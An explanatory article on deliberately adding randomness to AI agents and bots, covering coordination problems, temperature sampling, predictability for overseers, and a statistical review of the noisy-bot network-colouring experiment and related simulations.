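# Deliberate randomness in AI agents: how it can help groups, and what it does to oversight

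## What randomness in an agent means, and why groups get stuck

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out, usually many times and without a person approving each step. Most designers want an agent to do the same thing whenever it meets the same situation. Some want it to set its usual rule aside on a small, fixed share of occasions and pick an action at random. This is deliberate randomness, meaning variation in behaviour that a designer adds on purpose and with a chosen probability.

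The case for deliberate randomness in AI agents rests mostly on how it can help groups. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on people and machines acting together, concludes that very simple bots may help a group stuck in a poor arrangement by making random moves. Objections come from the people who have to test an agent, rely on it or answer for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts variation between runs as a liability, and takes its standard from aviation and nuclear power. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they often mean different things by "predictable".

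### Coordination problems and local minima

In a coordination problem, everyone wants the same result, each member sees only part of the situation, and the result depends on how the members' choices fit together. The choices may have to match, as when drivers settle on one side of the road, or differ, as when drivers try to avoid the same traffic jam. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017) gives the example of complex goods made at many sites. People at each site solve their own work and supply problems, but the best local choices may still leave the overall problem unsolved.

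This can happen in timetabling. *Scheduling Agents*, by Meisels and Kaplansky, describes organisations whose departments timetable their staff independently under some shared constraints, then have to ask one another for changes when the timetables are combined. Suppose that Biology and Chemistry each teach one two-hour class to the same part-time students, who can come in on only one day a week. Each department can hold its class on Monday or Thursday. If both choose Thursday, students can attend both classes in full. If both choose Monday, the classes overlap and every student misses an hour. If the departments choose different days, every student misses a whole class.

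| Hours each student misses per week | Chemistry on Monday | Chemistry on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology on Monday** | 1 | 2 |
| **Biology on Thursday** | 2 | 0 |

Both departments start on Monday. Biology's office finds that if it moved while Chemistry stayed on Monday, the loss would rise from one hour to two, so it stays. Chemistry's office makes the same calculation and stays too. Neither office has made a mistake. The table includes a timetable with no clash, but the departments will never reach it if each considers only its own move.

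The departments are in a local minimum, a state that no single member can improve alone, although a better state exists for the group. If loss is pictured as height, the group sits in a hollow where every single step leads uphill, and there is a deeper valley further off. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2016) describes the usual warning sign, which is that changing any one variable brings no improvement. The departments stay there because they follow a greedy rule, meaning that each always chooses the action that looks best from its own position at that moment.

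Now suppose Biology's office moves to Thursday at random, which raises the loss from one hour to two. After that one random move, the ordinary greedy rule is enough to make Chemistry's office follow, because following cuts the loss from two hours to none. But if Biology's office reconsiders before Chemistry's does, it will go back to Monday, because that cuts the loss from two hours to one. The offices can also lose the good timetable if they keep making random moves after finding it.

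Two departments could avoid this by telephoning each other. The problem is serious when the group is large or when members see only their neighbours, as in the network-colouring experiment, where slightly random bots helped groups of people finish the task.

Groups can also get unstuck without randomness. In distributed breakout, stuck agents add weight to the conflict they are stuck on until staying put looks worse than moving. In the timetable, the Monday overlap starts with a weight of one hour. If the weight rises to three, moving alone, at two hours, becomes the better choice. But every member has to track the same weights, which people in a mixed group won't do. The method can also fail among machines. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) compared a descendant of breakout with a randomised rival, the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm, on sparse problems, where each agent shares constraints with few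 others. The breakout method failed to escape its local minima effectively and lost to the randomised one. An improved weighting method beat both after about 50 rounds, so a designer who chooses randomness should have a reason to prefer it to better weighting.

### Policies, draws and seeds

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy, such as "move if moving lowers the loss, otherwise stay", always gives the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. For example, Biology's office might follow the greedy rule with probability 0.9 and otherwise pick one of the two days at random. The noise level is the probability of ignoring the greedy rule, here 10%. Half of the random picks will land on the day the greedy rule would have chosen anyway, so the office departs from the rule only 5%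 of the time.

A computer turns probabilities into an action by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking which range it falls into. For a stuck office, numbers below 0.95 could mean "stay" and the rest "move", so a draw of 0.31 would keep the class on Monday and a draw of 0.97 would move it.

That number is rarely physically random. It normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a long sequence of random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) conclude from this that "stochastic" doesn't mean "unrepeatable". Anyone who has the policy, the seed and a record of what the agent observed can work out each of its random choices exactly, though for everyone else those choices remain a matter of probability.

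### How a language model picks its next word

Most current agents contain a language model, which adds random draws of its own. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

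The formula contains a setting called temperature. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a human, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing.

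| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass to a human | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Refuse | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

All three columns use the same scores. A higher temperature makes the odds more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely token. Suppose the draw is 0.70. At temperature 0.5 that falls within the first range, which runs up to 0.869, and the agent looks up the order. At temperature 1.0 the first range ends at 0.637, so the same draw sends the customer to a human. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so in practice software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token. A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which tool the program uses and everything that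 follows.

Developers have less control over this than they used to. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature on Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still lists a seed setting, but marks it as deprecated and says only that the system will make a best effort to repeat a result. With models like these, a designer who wants an agent to act at random exactly 10% of the time has to make the draw in ordinary code outside the model. That is probably better anyway, because the designer can then state the probability and keep the seed.

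### Three things people call random

The timetabling office's 10% noise level is deliberate randomness, because somebody chose it and can say how large it is.

Incidental nondeterminism is variation that nobody chose, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. It can disturb an agent even when the designer wanted some randomness, because it changes the probabilities the agent samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that the changes were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the next token is uncertain.

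Behaviour can also be unpredictable to an observer without being random. *Free Will and Physics* describes an imaginary coin-operated machine with cogs hidden in a box. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each give ten billion internal states. From outside, the machine looks close to spontaneous, but someone who knew its design and the position of the cogs could predict every move. Skill can also make a system hard to predict. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) discusses systems that are better than people at reaching a goal. An observer can expect such a system to win and still be unable to predict its moves. Yampolskiy quotes another writer who says this kind of surprise is "not at all like noise or randomness".

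The labels matter because each case has a different remedy. If the randomness is deliberate, an overseer can ask the designer for the probabilities. Incidental nondeterminism requires engineering work on the machines. The only remedy for plain ignorance is to learn more about the agent, because there are no probabilities to list.

Ordinary sampling from a language model fits none of these labels neatly. The developer, or the company that serves the model, decided that the model should sample, but nobody at the customer-service firm decided that one complaint in five should go to a human. The 0.202 probability came out of training. A firm that wants to defend the variation as a design choice would have to set the probability of the *action*.

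### A known policy and an unforeseeable action

An agent choosing among three options might follow its greedy rule 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three at random. An overseer who knows this policy completely can calculate that the greedy option has a probability of about 93% (0.9 plus a third of 0.1) and the other two about 3% each. Over 1,000 independent choices, the overseer should expect about 67 departures from the greedy option, and would rarely see fewer than 50 or more than 85. If there were 120, the agent would almost certainly not be following the policy its designer described. Always predicting the greedy option would be right about 93% of the time, but the overseer could not tell in advance which choices would be the exceptions.

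Conversely, an agent can respond identically each time it gets the same input, while nobody knows what it will do with an input it has never had. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can use its past behaviour to rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The analysis assumes data in which every possibility turns up sometimes. A fully deterministic policy would not supply that data, but an agent that explores a little shows an observer more of what it might do.

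An agent can be predictable in its policy or in its individual actions, and overseers differ in which of these they need. Security patrols are the clearest case for a predictable policy with unpredictable actions. Suppose one guard has to cover two gates. If the guard always stands at the north gate, an intruder who knows this enters through the south gate. If the guard tosses a coin each morning to choose a gate, and the intruder knows about the coin but not how it fell, the guard catches half of all attempts. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general argument that once an attacker can see the day's random choice before acting, the defender does no better on average than with the best fixed arrangement.

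Real security patrols have used this principle. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) cites scheduling programs at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals, both designed on the assumption that attackers study the patrol probabilities before they strike. In a class of games that includes the airport's, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who has studied the probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who has observed nothing, so the defender doesn't need to know which kind of attacker to expect. The head of airport security needs to know that each terminal gets its share of patrols, but knowing today's route in advance would only add a risk of leaks.

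Courts and insurers, too, can mostly work from the policy. Lexin Zhou and colleagues point out in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that liability depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the risk. A designer who set a 3% chance of a harmful action could have foreseen the harm, even though the action was chosen at random. The paper also holds that more predictable systems are preferable, other things being equal, but it is mainly concerned with forecasting whether a system will succeed and stay safe. It accepts that forecasting everything a system does is often impractical and sometimes unwanted. Deliberate randomness can meet the demand for predictable success and safety if the chance of a bad outcome is known and small.

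A person standing next to a robot needs the action. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define predictability as whether someone who knows the task can anticipate the robot's motion, and they warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. Knowing that lunges make up 3% of movements is no help to someone within reach of the arm. Customers and compliance auditors are in a milder version of the same position. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that varying sequences of actions make an agent's conduct harder to audit, though they allow that open-ended creative work may not need such consistency. (They call this property "consistency", as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). "Predictability" in both works means that an agent's stated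 confidence matches how often it is right.)

Some overseers set requirements for both an agent's actions and its error rate. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and also sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

When an agent has to satisfy both demands, much depends on whether its randomness works only while it stays secret. The guard's does, because announcing the gate in advance removes the benefit. Biology's random move to Thursday works just as well if the office announces it first, and Chemistry can then follow sooner. When the members of a group share a goal, an agent can often make its random choice early and publish the result before acting on it, so that the people around it know what is coming.

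## The experiment in which slightly random bots helped human groups

The main evidence that deliberate randomness can free a stuck group of people comes from an online colouring game. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, replaced three players in most groups with bots, simple programs that followed a fixed rule and contained no language model. Groups with bots finished sooner than all-human groups when the bots held the best-connected positions and picked their colour at random 10% of the time.

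### The colouring game

Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and ran 230 games. Each game had 20 players connected in a network. A player could switch between green, orange and purple at any time. To win, the group had to reach a state within five minutes in which no two neighbours (directly linked players) had the same colour.

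Players could see only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so someone with no clashes could not tell whether any remained elsewhere in the network. Everyone received $2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to $3. The bonus shrank over time and disappeared if the group failed, even for players who had cleared their own clashes.

The software built a new network for each game. It added positions one at a time and linked each new one to two existing positions, favouring those that already had many links. This produced a few hubs and many positions with only two or three neighbours. Every network needed exactly three colours, but the puzzles varied a lot in difficulty. The number of correct colourings ranged from 13,824 in the easiest network to six in the hardest, and those six were all the same solution with the colours swapped.

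Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours and both are green, and each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour. Whichever colour either of them picks, it will clash with a neighbour's. Shirado and Christakis call this an unresolvable conflict. If Ann's orange neighbour turned purple, Ann could take orange. But that neighbour may have no clashes and so no reason to change colour. It also can't see Bob, so it doesn't know that Ann is stuck.

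### What the bots did

Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds, which is about how long people took to react in a pilot test. With a probability equal to its noise level (0%, 10% or 30%), it picked one of the three colours at random. Otherwise it followed a greedy rule, taking the colour least common among its neighbours and keeping its current colour if that was already among the least common. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021), which simulated the game without people, calls this a "randomness-first" rule.

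Because a third of the random picks land on the colour the bot already has, a bot with 10% noise changes colour at random in about 7% of its decisions, or between two and three times a minute. If Ann's orange neighbour is such a bot, it will pick purple at random about once every 45 seconds on average. If purple suits the bot's other neighbours equally well, the bot will stay purple under the greedy rule, and Ann will have time to take orange. If purple causes a clash, the bot will usually change again 1.5 seconds later, unless somebody nearby has reacted first.

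The bots' positions also varied between games. They took the three positions with the most neighbours (typically six or more each), the three with the fewest, or three at random. Three noise levels and three placements made nine conditions, with 20 games in each. Each of these games had 17 people and three bots, and the people did not know that bots were playing. Another 30 games had 20 people and no bots.

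Shirado and Christakis ran a further 20 games to compare the bots with a partial solution fixed in advance. They worked out every correct colouring of the network, chose one at random, and locked the three best-connected positions to their colours in that solution. This takes knowledge of the whole network, which a member of a real group would rarely have. Locking positions without that knowledge would be risky, because assigning the three colours at random made the puzzle impossible in 62% of simulations.

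### Results

Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with central bots at 10% noise solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds, 56% less. The p-value for the difference in finishing times was 0.015, so a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time if the bots made no difference. The table gives the games solved and the median time for each bot condition, counting an unsolved game as 300 seconds.

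| | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central bots** | 12 of 20, 170.6 s | 17 of 20, 103.1 s | 10 of 20, 298.1 s |
| **Peripheral bots** | 10 of 20, 267.2 s | 13 of 20, 159.3 s | 14 of 20, 70.6 s |
| **Randomly placed bots** | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269.1 s | 10 of 20, 297.3 s |

In seven of these nine conditions, groups with bots solved a smaller share of their games than all-human groups did. None of those shortfalls is statistically reliable, but they do rule out the simple claim that adding bots, or adding noisy bots, helps. In total, groups solved 31 of 60 games with no-noise bots, 41 of 60 with 10% noise, which is about the same rate as all-human groups, and 34 of 60 with 30% noise. So a little noise made the bots better than bots without noise, but it made them better than the people they replaced only in the central positions.

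Groups with peripheral bots at 30% noise had the shortest median time of all, at 70.6 seconds, although six of the 20 groups never finished. The difference from people alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.285), and Shirado and Christakis draw no conclusion from it. The result may well be luck, but it doesn't fit the simple conclusion that 30% is too much noise and that the edge of the network is the wrong place for it. It also shows how much the results of 20 games can vary.

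Groups with the locked positions solved 18 of 20 games, and the median time was 133.1 seconds. These games did not differ significantly from the ones with central 10% bots (p = 0.675). Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots were "equally as effective" as a solution worked out in advance. That is too strong, because a comparison of 20 games with 20 could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, it is remarkable that bots using only local information came close to the results of giving groups part of the solution.

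Human players also added some useful noise. In one all-human game, no player could improve matters after 105 seconds, and the group finished at 245 seconds only after some players had made moves that looked wrong from their own positions. Across the all-human games, groups did best when their three best-connected members made such moves at 2% to 10% of opportunities. This pattern comes from only 30 games, and nobody assigned those players to be erratic, so it can't show cause and effect. But it fits the bot results, in which moderate noise at the centre also helped.

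### How the effect spread

Shirado and Christakis argue that the three bots helped by changing how people played with each other, and not only by clearing up the clashes around the bots themselves. The researchers counted errant choices, meaning colour changes that leave a player with more clashes than before. In games without bots, people made errant choices at about 4% of their opportunities.

Central bots with no noise made players steadier. Groups had fewer conflicts at any one time, but the unresolvable ones lasted longer, and players with a moderate number of neighbours were the most likely to get caught in them. Bots with 30% noise unsettled the whole network. Even players far from the centre became more erratic, and the number of conflicts rose. Unresolvable conflicts were shorter than in all-human games by one of the paper's measures and about as long by another.

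At 10% noise, well-connected people made more errant choices and people at the edges of the network made fewer. For every additional 10% of a person's neighbours that were bots, the odds of an errant choice rose by about a fifth. Groups had fewer clashes, and unresolvable ones took up less time, even on links between people who had no bot as a neighbour. The example of Ann and Bob shows how this can happen. Bob has no link to the bot, but when the bot turns purple and Ann takes orange, his clash also disappears.

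Part of this pattern follows from the groups finishing faster. The measure for individual links adds up the seconds each one spent in unresolvable conflict, and the game stopped as soon as the group succeeded. A group that plays for 100 seconds therefore has less time to accumulate conflict on every link than one that plays for 230. The errant choices are better evidence of spread because they are measured as a rate per opportunity. They suggest that people near a slightly random bot became slightly more random too. In a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature*, Gächter also interprets the result this way, saying that the bots helped by departing from the locally best move and by nudging people to do the same.

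This complicates the idea of a known noise level, because the designer set only the bots' noise, at 10%. The total randomness in the group also depended on how people responded.

### What people made of the bots

Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more games, with 340 new players, to test whether the effect depended on hiding the bots. They reused the 20 networks from the successful condition and again put bots with 10% randomness at the centre, but marked each bot with a letter B on its neighbours' screens. The typical finishing time rose from 103.1 to 153.4 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.435). The time spent in unresolvable conflicts was similar.

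With 20 games on each side, the data are compatible with no slowdown from disclosure, but also with one large enough to remove a good part of the benefit. The disclosed games were still faster than the all-human ones, but the paper reports no test of that difference.

The players knew which of their neighbours were bots, but not that the bots sometimes acted at random, how often they did so, or which decisions were random. One player assumed that the bots more or less knew what they were doing, and concentrated on the humans. Another kept changing colour so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. If players had been told that a tenth of a bot's decisions were random, they might have waited for it to settle or ignored it, but the experiment can't show which.

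After each game in the main experiment, players rated how satisfied they were with their neighbours' actions on a five-point scale. The noisier the bots next to them, the less satisfied they were, even after the analysis allowed for whether the group had won. People preferred the bots with no noise, which helped the group less. Christakis described people's attitude more favourably in Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, summing it up as not caring about a bot "if you're helping me do my job".

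This makes sense given those people's position in the network, because a neighbour of a noisy bot sees it spoil a settled arrangement for no apparent reason, while the benefit may appear several links away. A company that tuned its agents by asking the people who work directly with them would probably remove the randomness, and might never find out that the group had become slower.

### How strong the evidence is

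One of the nine bot conditions beat groups without bots, with a p-value of 0.015. With nine comparisons, there is a fair chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises 0.015 to 0.135, which is not significant by that standard.

The Bonferroni correction is severe, and there are reasons not to rely on it alone. Shirado and Christakis first tested whether all ten groups of games (the nine bot conditions and the all-human one) had the same pattern of finishing times, and rejected that hypothesis (p = 0.024). This guards against singling out a condition that did well only by chance. But it shows only that some conditions differed from others. The result could be partly due to bots that made groups slower, so it doesn't establish that groups with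 the central 10% bots did better than all-human groups.

They also repeated the main comparison with four other tests, which gave p-values between 0.005 and 0.031. Only the lowest stays below 0.05 when multiplied by nine (0.045). It comes from the test that adjusted for the number of solutions each network had, which is arguably the fairest of the five because each game used a new network and some conditions could have drawn easier puzzles. Still, a result that passes only one test out of five is fragile. No correction would have been needed if they had preregistered a prediction that this condition would do best, but the paper mentions no such prediction.

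The third piece of support is a regression on the 180 games with bots, which estimates how quickly unsolved groups finish from one moment to the next. In its simple form, 10% noise raised that rate by a factor of 1.7 compared with no noise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.8. This is the cleanest evidence about randomness itself, because it compares bots with bots and uses 60 games at each noise level. (Shirado and Christakis write that central placement had a significant effect of its own as well, but their table of estimates gives it p = 0.109.)

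A fuller version of the regression let the effect of noise depend on placement and on the number of solutions. As in the headline comparison, the combination of 10% noise and central placement stood out (p = 0.019), and its advantage shrank as networks had more solutions. That fits the theory, since a group with many possible solutions is less likely to need noise to get unstuck. The size of the estimate means very little, though. The estimated effect of the combination is a factor of about 1,000, with a confidence interval from 3 to 359,000. The factor is so large partly because it describes a hypothetical network with only one correct colouring, while the real networks had at least six. The regression also uses the same 20 central games as the headline comparison, so the two aren't independent findings.

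Shirado and Christakis chose the number of games so that they could detect a difference of at least 30% in how many games groups solved. The difference they found was smaller, at 18 percentage points (85% against 67%). Fisher's exact test on those two counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.2. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that bots helped groups finish sooner than that they helped more groups finish.

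The finding that slightly random bots outperform rigidly greedy ones in this game is reasonably well supported. The finding that they also outperform people, cutting the solution time by more than half, is promising but comes from a single experimental condition of 20 games.

### What the game left out

The game ended when the group succeeded, so nobody measured what the bots would have done next, but it can be estimated. At each decision, a 10% bot has roughly a 7% chance of randomly changing colour. With three bots deciding every 1.5 seconds, one would change about eight seconds after the group had won. A central bot has six or more neighbours, so most such changes would cause a clash. If everyone else kept their colours, the bot's greedy rule would normally fix the clash at its next decision. But people react in about the same time, and a person who changed colour to avoid clashing with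 the bot could cause new clashes.

Some real tasks, such as preparing a timetable for print, end when the group finds a solution, so random moves can't disrupt it afterwards. In tasks that continue, such as routing deliveries or sharing machines, somebody has to reduce the randomness at the right moment, and a bot that sees only its neighbours can't tell when that is.

The pay rules also helped the bots. Gächter points out that many real organisations give people local reasons to coordinate, which might make them unwilling to leave an arrangement that suits them. In the colouring game, a player lost nothing by accepting a clash for the good of the group, but a department head whose budget depends on the department's own timetable would lose by doing the same.

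Gächter compares this with a classic game in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and a rabbit, which either can catch alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a rabbit gets nothing. Models of such games predict that players who occasionally make mistakes will end up with the safe but poorer choice, and experiments with large groups in which everyone plays everyone have found the same. Random moves can therefore push a group towards the worse outcome when players lose a lot from a failed attempt to coordinate. Gächter suggests repeating the network experiment with both local and group rewards.

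Shirado and Christakis note that they did not vary group size, the shape of the network, the share of bots, or the presence of rules or sanctions. Speaking to Scientific American, Iain Couzin, who studies group behaviour in animals and people and was not involved in the work, praised the simplified design for the control it gave the researchers but warned against using such bots "willy-nilly".

### Replications and later experiments

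No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared in the nine years since. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, a searchable register of replication attempts, covers more than 4,400 original findings. FORRT's *Nature* page lists 27 studies from that journal, including a 2015 network experiment on visible wealth that another team successfully repeated, but not the bot experiment. The register may have missed an attempt.

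Single findings like this one have a mixed record when repeated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About half held up, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. The colouring experiment randomly assigned thousands of people to its conditions, which is better than many of those studies did, but its key comparison rests on 50 games. A repeat could well find a real but much smaller benefit.

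Follow-up work has mostly changed the task. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis had bots suggest changes to who was linked to whom in a game about contributing to a common fund. *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (2024) added bots to a word-search game, and neither study tests the colouring result.

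In the closest later experiment on noise, noise hindered groups instead of helping them. Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*, put 3,456 people into 216 groups of 16 and asked each group to agree on one of two colours. Half of each group earned more if red won and the other half if blue did. The experiment used no bots. Instead, players' screens occasionally showed the wrong colour for a neighbour. Without noise, 24 of 72 groups reached agreement. With a 5% chance of error on each affected link, 18 of 72 did, and with a 10% chance, 9 of 72 did. The groups that succeeded also took longer when there was noise.

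Jones and Christakis preregistered this comparison; the 2017 paper does not mention preregistration. They suggest that people in the agreement game already switched colours readily enough to avoid gridlock, so false information could only mislead them. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in at least two ways. The 2017 experiment asked neighbours to choose different colours and added random actions, while the agreement game asked everyone to choose the same colour and added false reports. These results don't show which difference mattered.

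A direct repeat of the 2017 experiment would need to be much larger than the original. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 67% to 85% in games solved, researchers would need roughly 85 games with centrally placed bots that choose at random 10% of the time and 85 with people alone, or about 3,100 players. Comparing finishing times would take fewer players, unless the true effect is smaller than the one Shirado and Christakis found.

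## How much randomness frees a stuck group, and when it does harm

When people and bots play together, the effect of the bots' noise is hard to separate from that of people's reactions to it. In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu avoided this problem by studying only bots. They also used a simpler colouring game, with two colours instead of three.

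Anyone who can see a whole two-colour network can solve it at once by making one agent green, its neighbours orange, their neighbours green, and so on. Agents that see only their neighbours can still get stuck, and the smallest group in which this happens has six members.

### The six-agent bowtie

The two agents in the middle, Left and Right, are neighbours. Each also has two outer neighbours, which have no other links. The researchers call this shape a bowtie.

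Suppose Left and Right are both green and all four outer agents are orange. The only clash is between Left and Right. If Left turned orange, it would stop clashing with Right but would clash with both its outer neighbours, so one clash would become two. The same goes for Right. Each outer agent already differs in colour from its only neighbour, so it has no reason to change. Under the greedy rule, no agent will ever change colour again, although the group is three changes away from a solution (Left to orange and its two outer neighbours to green).

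The researchers checked every possible start to find out how often this happens. The agents take turns in a random order that stays the same from round to round, as specified in *The dual problems of coordination and anti-coordination on random bipartite graphs* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021). Six agents have 720 possible orders and 64 possible starting colourings, which makes 46,080 equally likely starts. Of these, 11,136 (29/120, or about 24%) end in gridlock and the rest end in a solution, all within two rounds.

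The fraction can also be worked out by hand. Suppose Left has its first turn before Right. At Right's first turn, it takes the colour that fewer of its three neighbours have, so it will match Left only if both its outer neighbours have the colour opposite to Left's. After that, neither central agent changes again, and the group is stuck. The chance of getting stuck is 11/36 if both of Right's outer neighbours have already had a turn, 17/120 if one has, and 1/4 if neither has. These cases happen 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time, so the overall chance is the weighted average, 29/120.

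One random change of colour by any of the six agents frees the group. If Left turns orange, both its outer neighbours have a turn before Left's next one. They turn green, so Left has no reason to change back. If one of Left's outer neighbours turns green instead, Left has two green neighbours and one orange one, so it turns orange at its next turn, and the other outer neighbour then turns green. The fixed order of turns prevents an agent from undoing its random move before its neighbours react, as Biology's office could do before Chemistry's office reacted in the timetabling example.

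### Four rules

The simulated agents all start from the greedy rule, which has three steps on a two-colour network:

1. If no neighbour has the agent's current colour, keep it.
2. Otherwise, if no neighbour has the other colour, switch to it.
3. Otherwise, take the colour that causes fewer clashes, and toss a coin if they are equal.

Each of the other rules adds one random step. The letter *p* stands for the noise level.

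| Rule | Name in the paper | What it adds to the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random first | Randomness-first | Before step 1: with probability *p*, pick either colour at random and end the turn |
| Random only in conflict | Memory-0 | Between steps 2 and 3: with probability *p*, pick either colour at random and end the turn |
| Random only in conflict, after a quiet period | Memory-*N* | The same as memory-0, but only if no neighbour has changed colour in the last *N* rounds |

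An agent following random first sometimes changes colour even when it has no clashes. An agent following either of the two conflict-triggered rules acts at random only when it has a clash that neither colour would remove. Such a clash is the two-colour version of the unresolvable conflict between Ann and Bob.

### How many agents have to be random

Let *r* be the share of agents that can act at random, while the others always follow the greedy rule. With random first, any of the six agents in a stuck bowtie can free it. The group stays stuck only if none of them can act at random, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)⁶. With a conflict-triggered rule, the outer agents have no clash and will never make a random choice, so only Left and Right count. The chances of permanent gridlock are therefore about

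random first: (29/120)(1 − *r*)⁶

conflict-triggered: (29/120)(1 − *r*)²

| Share of agents that can act at random | Random first | Conflict-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

To get down to 0.09 with the conflict-triggered rule, a designer would need to make about 39% of the agents random instead of 15%. The formulas matched simulations with a noise level of 50%, but they become less accurate when the noise is high, because agents may then move randomly before the group gets stuck.

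Neither formula includes the noise level, because both give the chance of ever getting free, not how long it takes. Half of all random picks leave the colour unchanged, so a lone random agent takes about 20 rounds on average to make its first random change with 10% noise, and about 200 with 1% noise.

A share of 0.15 corresponds to three bots in a group of 20. The experiment with people had the same numbers, and its bots used the "random first" rule. The researchers suggest that this rule may be why so few bots had such a large effect. That is plausible, since a bot that waited for a clash of its own could not have helped resolve a clash elsewhere. But the people in that experiment also made odd moves and had three colours to choose from, so 0.09 does not estimate how often such a group would stay stuck.

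### Too little noise and too much

For larger groups, the researchers divided the agents into two sides at random and added links only between the sides, so that every network had a two-colour solution. They simulated 50 or 500 agents, with an average of 2 or 20 neighbours each, and varied the share of random agents and the noise level from 0 to 1. They counted a network as unsolved if the group had not finished after 10,000 rounds.

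| Results for random first | 2 neighbours on average | 20 neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|
| **50 agents** | Best with many random agents at a low noise level; with too little noise, groups stay stuck | The less noise, the better |
| **500 agents** | No setting works well | The less noise, the better |

In all four kinds of network, groups also failed when nearly every decision was random, because agents kept breaking up arrangements that were already right.

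Agents with 20 neighbours rarely need noise. In the networks of 50 agents, each agent had links to about 80% of the other side, so an agent choosing greedily already took account of most of what mattered. A random choice there can also cause 20 clashes at once.

The large, sparse networks need noise to get unstuck, but noise also makes it unlikely that every agent is right at once. Suppose every agent uses random first with a noise level of 10%. Half of the random picks are right by luck, so each agent has the wrong colour about 5% of the time even when all its neighbours are right. The chance that 50 agents are all right at once is roughly 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. For 500 agents it is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, about seven in a trillion. Cutting the noise level to 1% would raise the chance for 500 agents to about 8%, but would also make random escapes ten times rarer.

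The conflict-triggered rules largely avoid this, because agents stop making random choices once their clashes are gone. When nearly all agents used the memory-0 rule, they did very well even in the large, sparse networks. Excess noise was still a problem in the large, dense ones, where a single clash lets an agent disturb 20 neighbours. The memory-1 rule, under which an agent first waits for a quiet round in which no neighbour changes, removed that problem too. If each neighbour has a 10% chance of changing in a given round, an agent with two neighbours finds both quiet 81% of the time, while an agent with 20 finds all of them quiet only 12% of the time, so the rule most restrains the agents that could do the most damage. When nearly all agents followed it, groups almost always found a solution, whatever the size of the network and the number of links.

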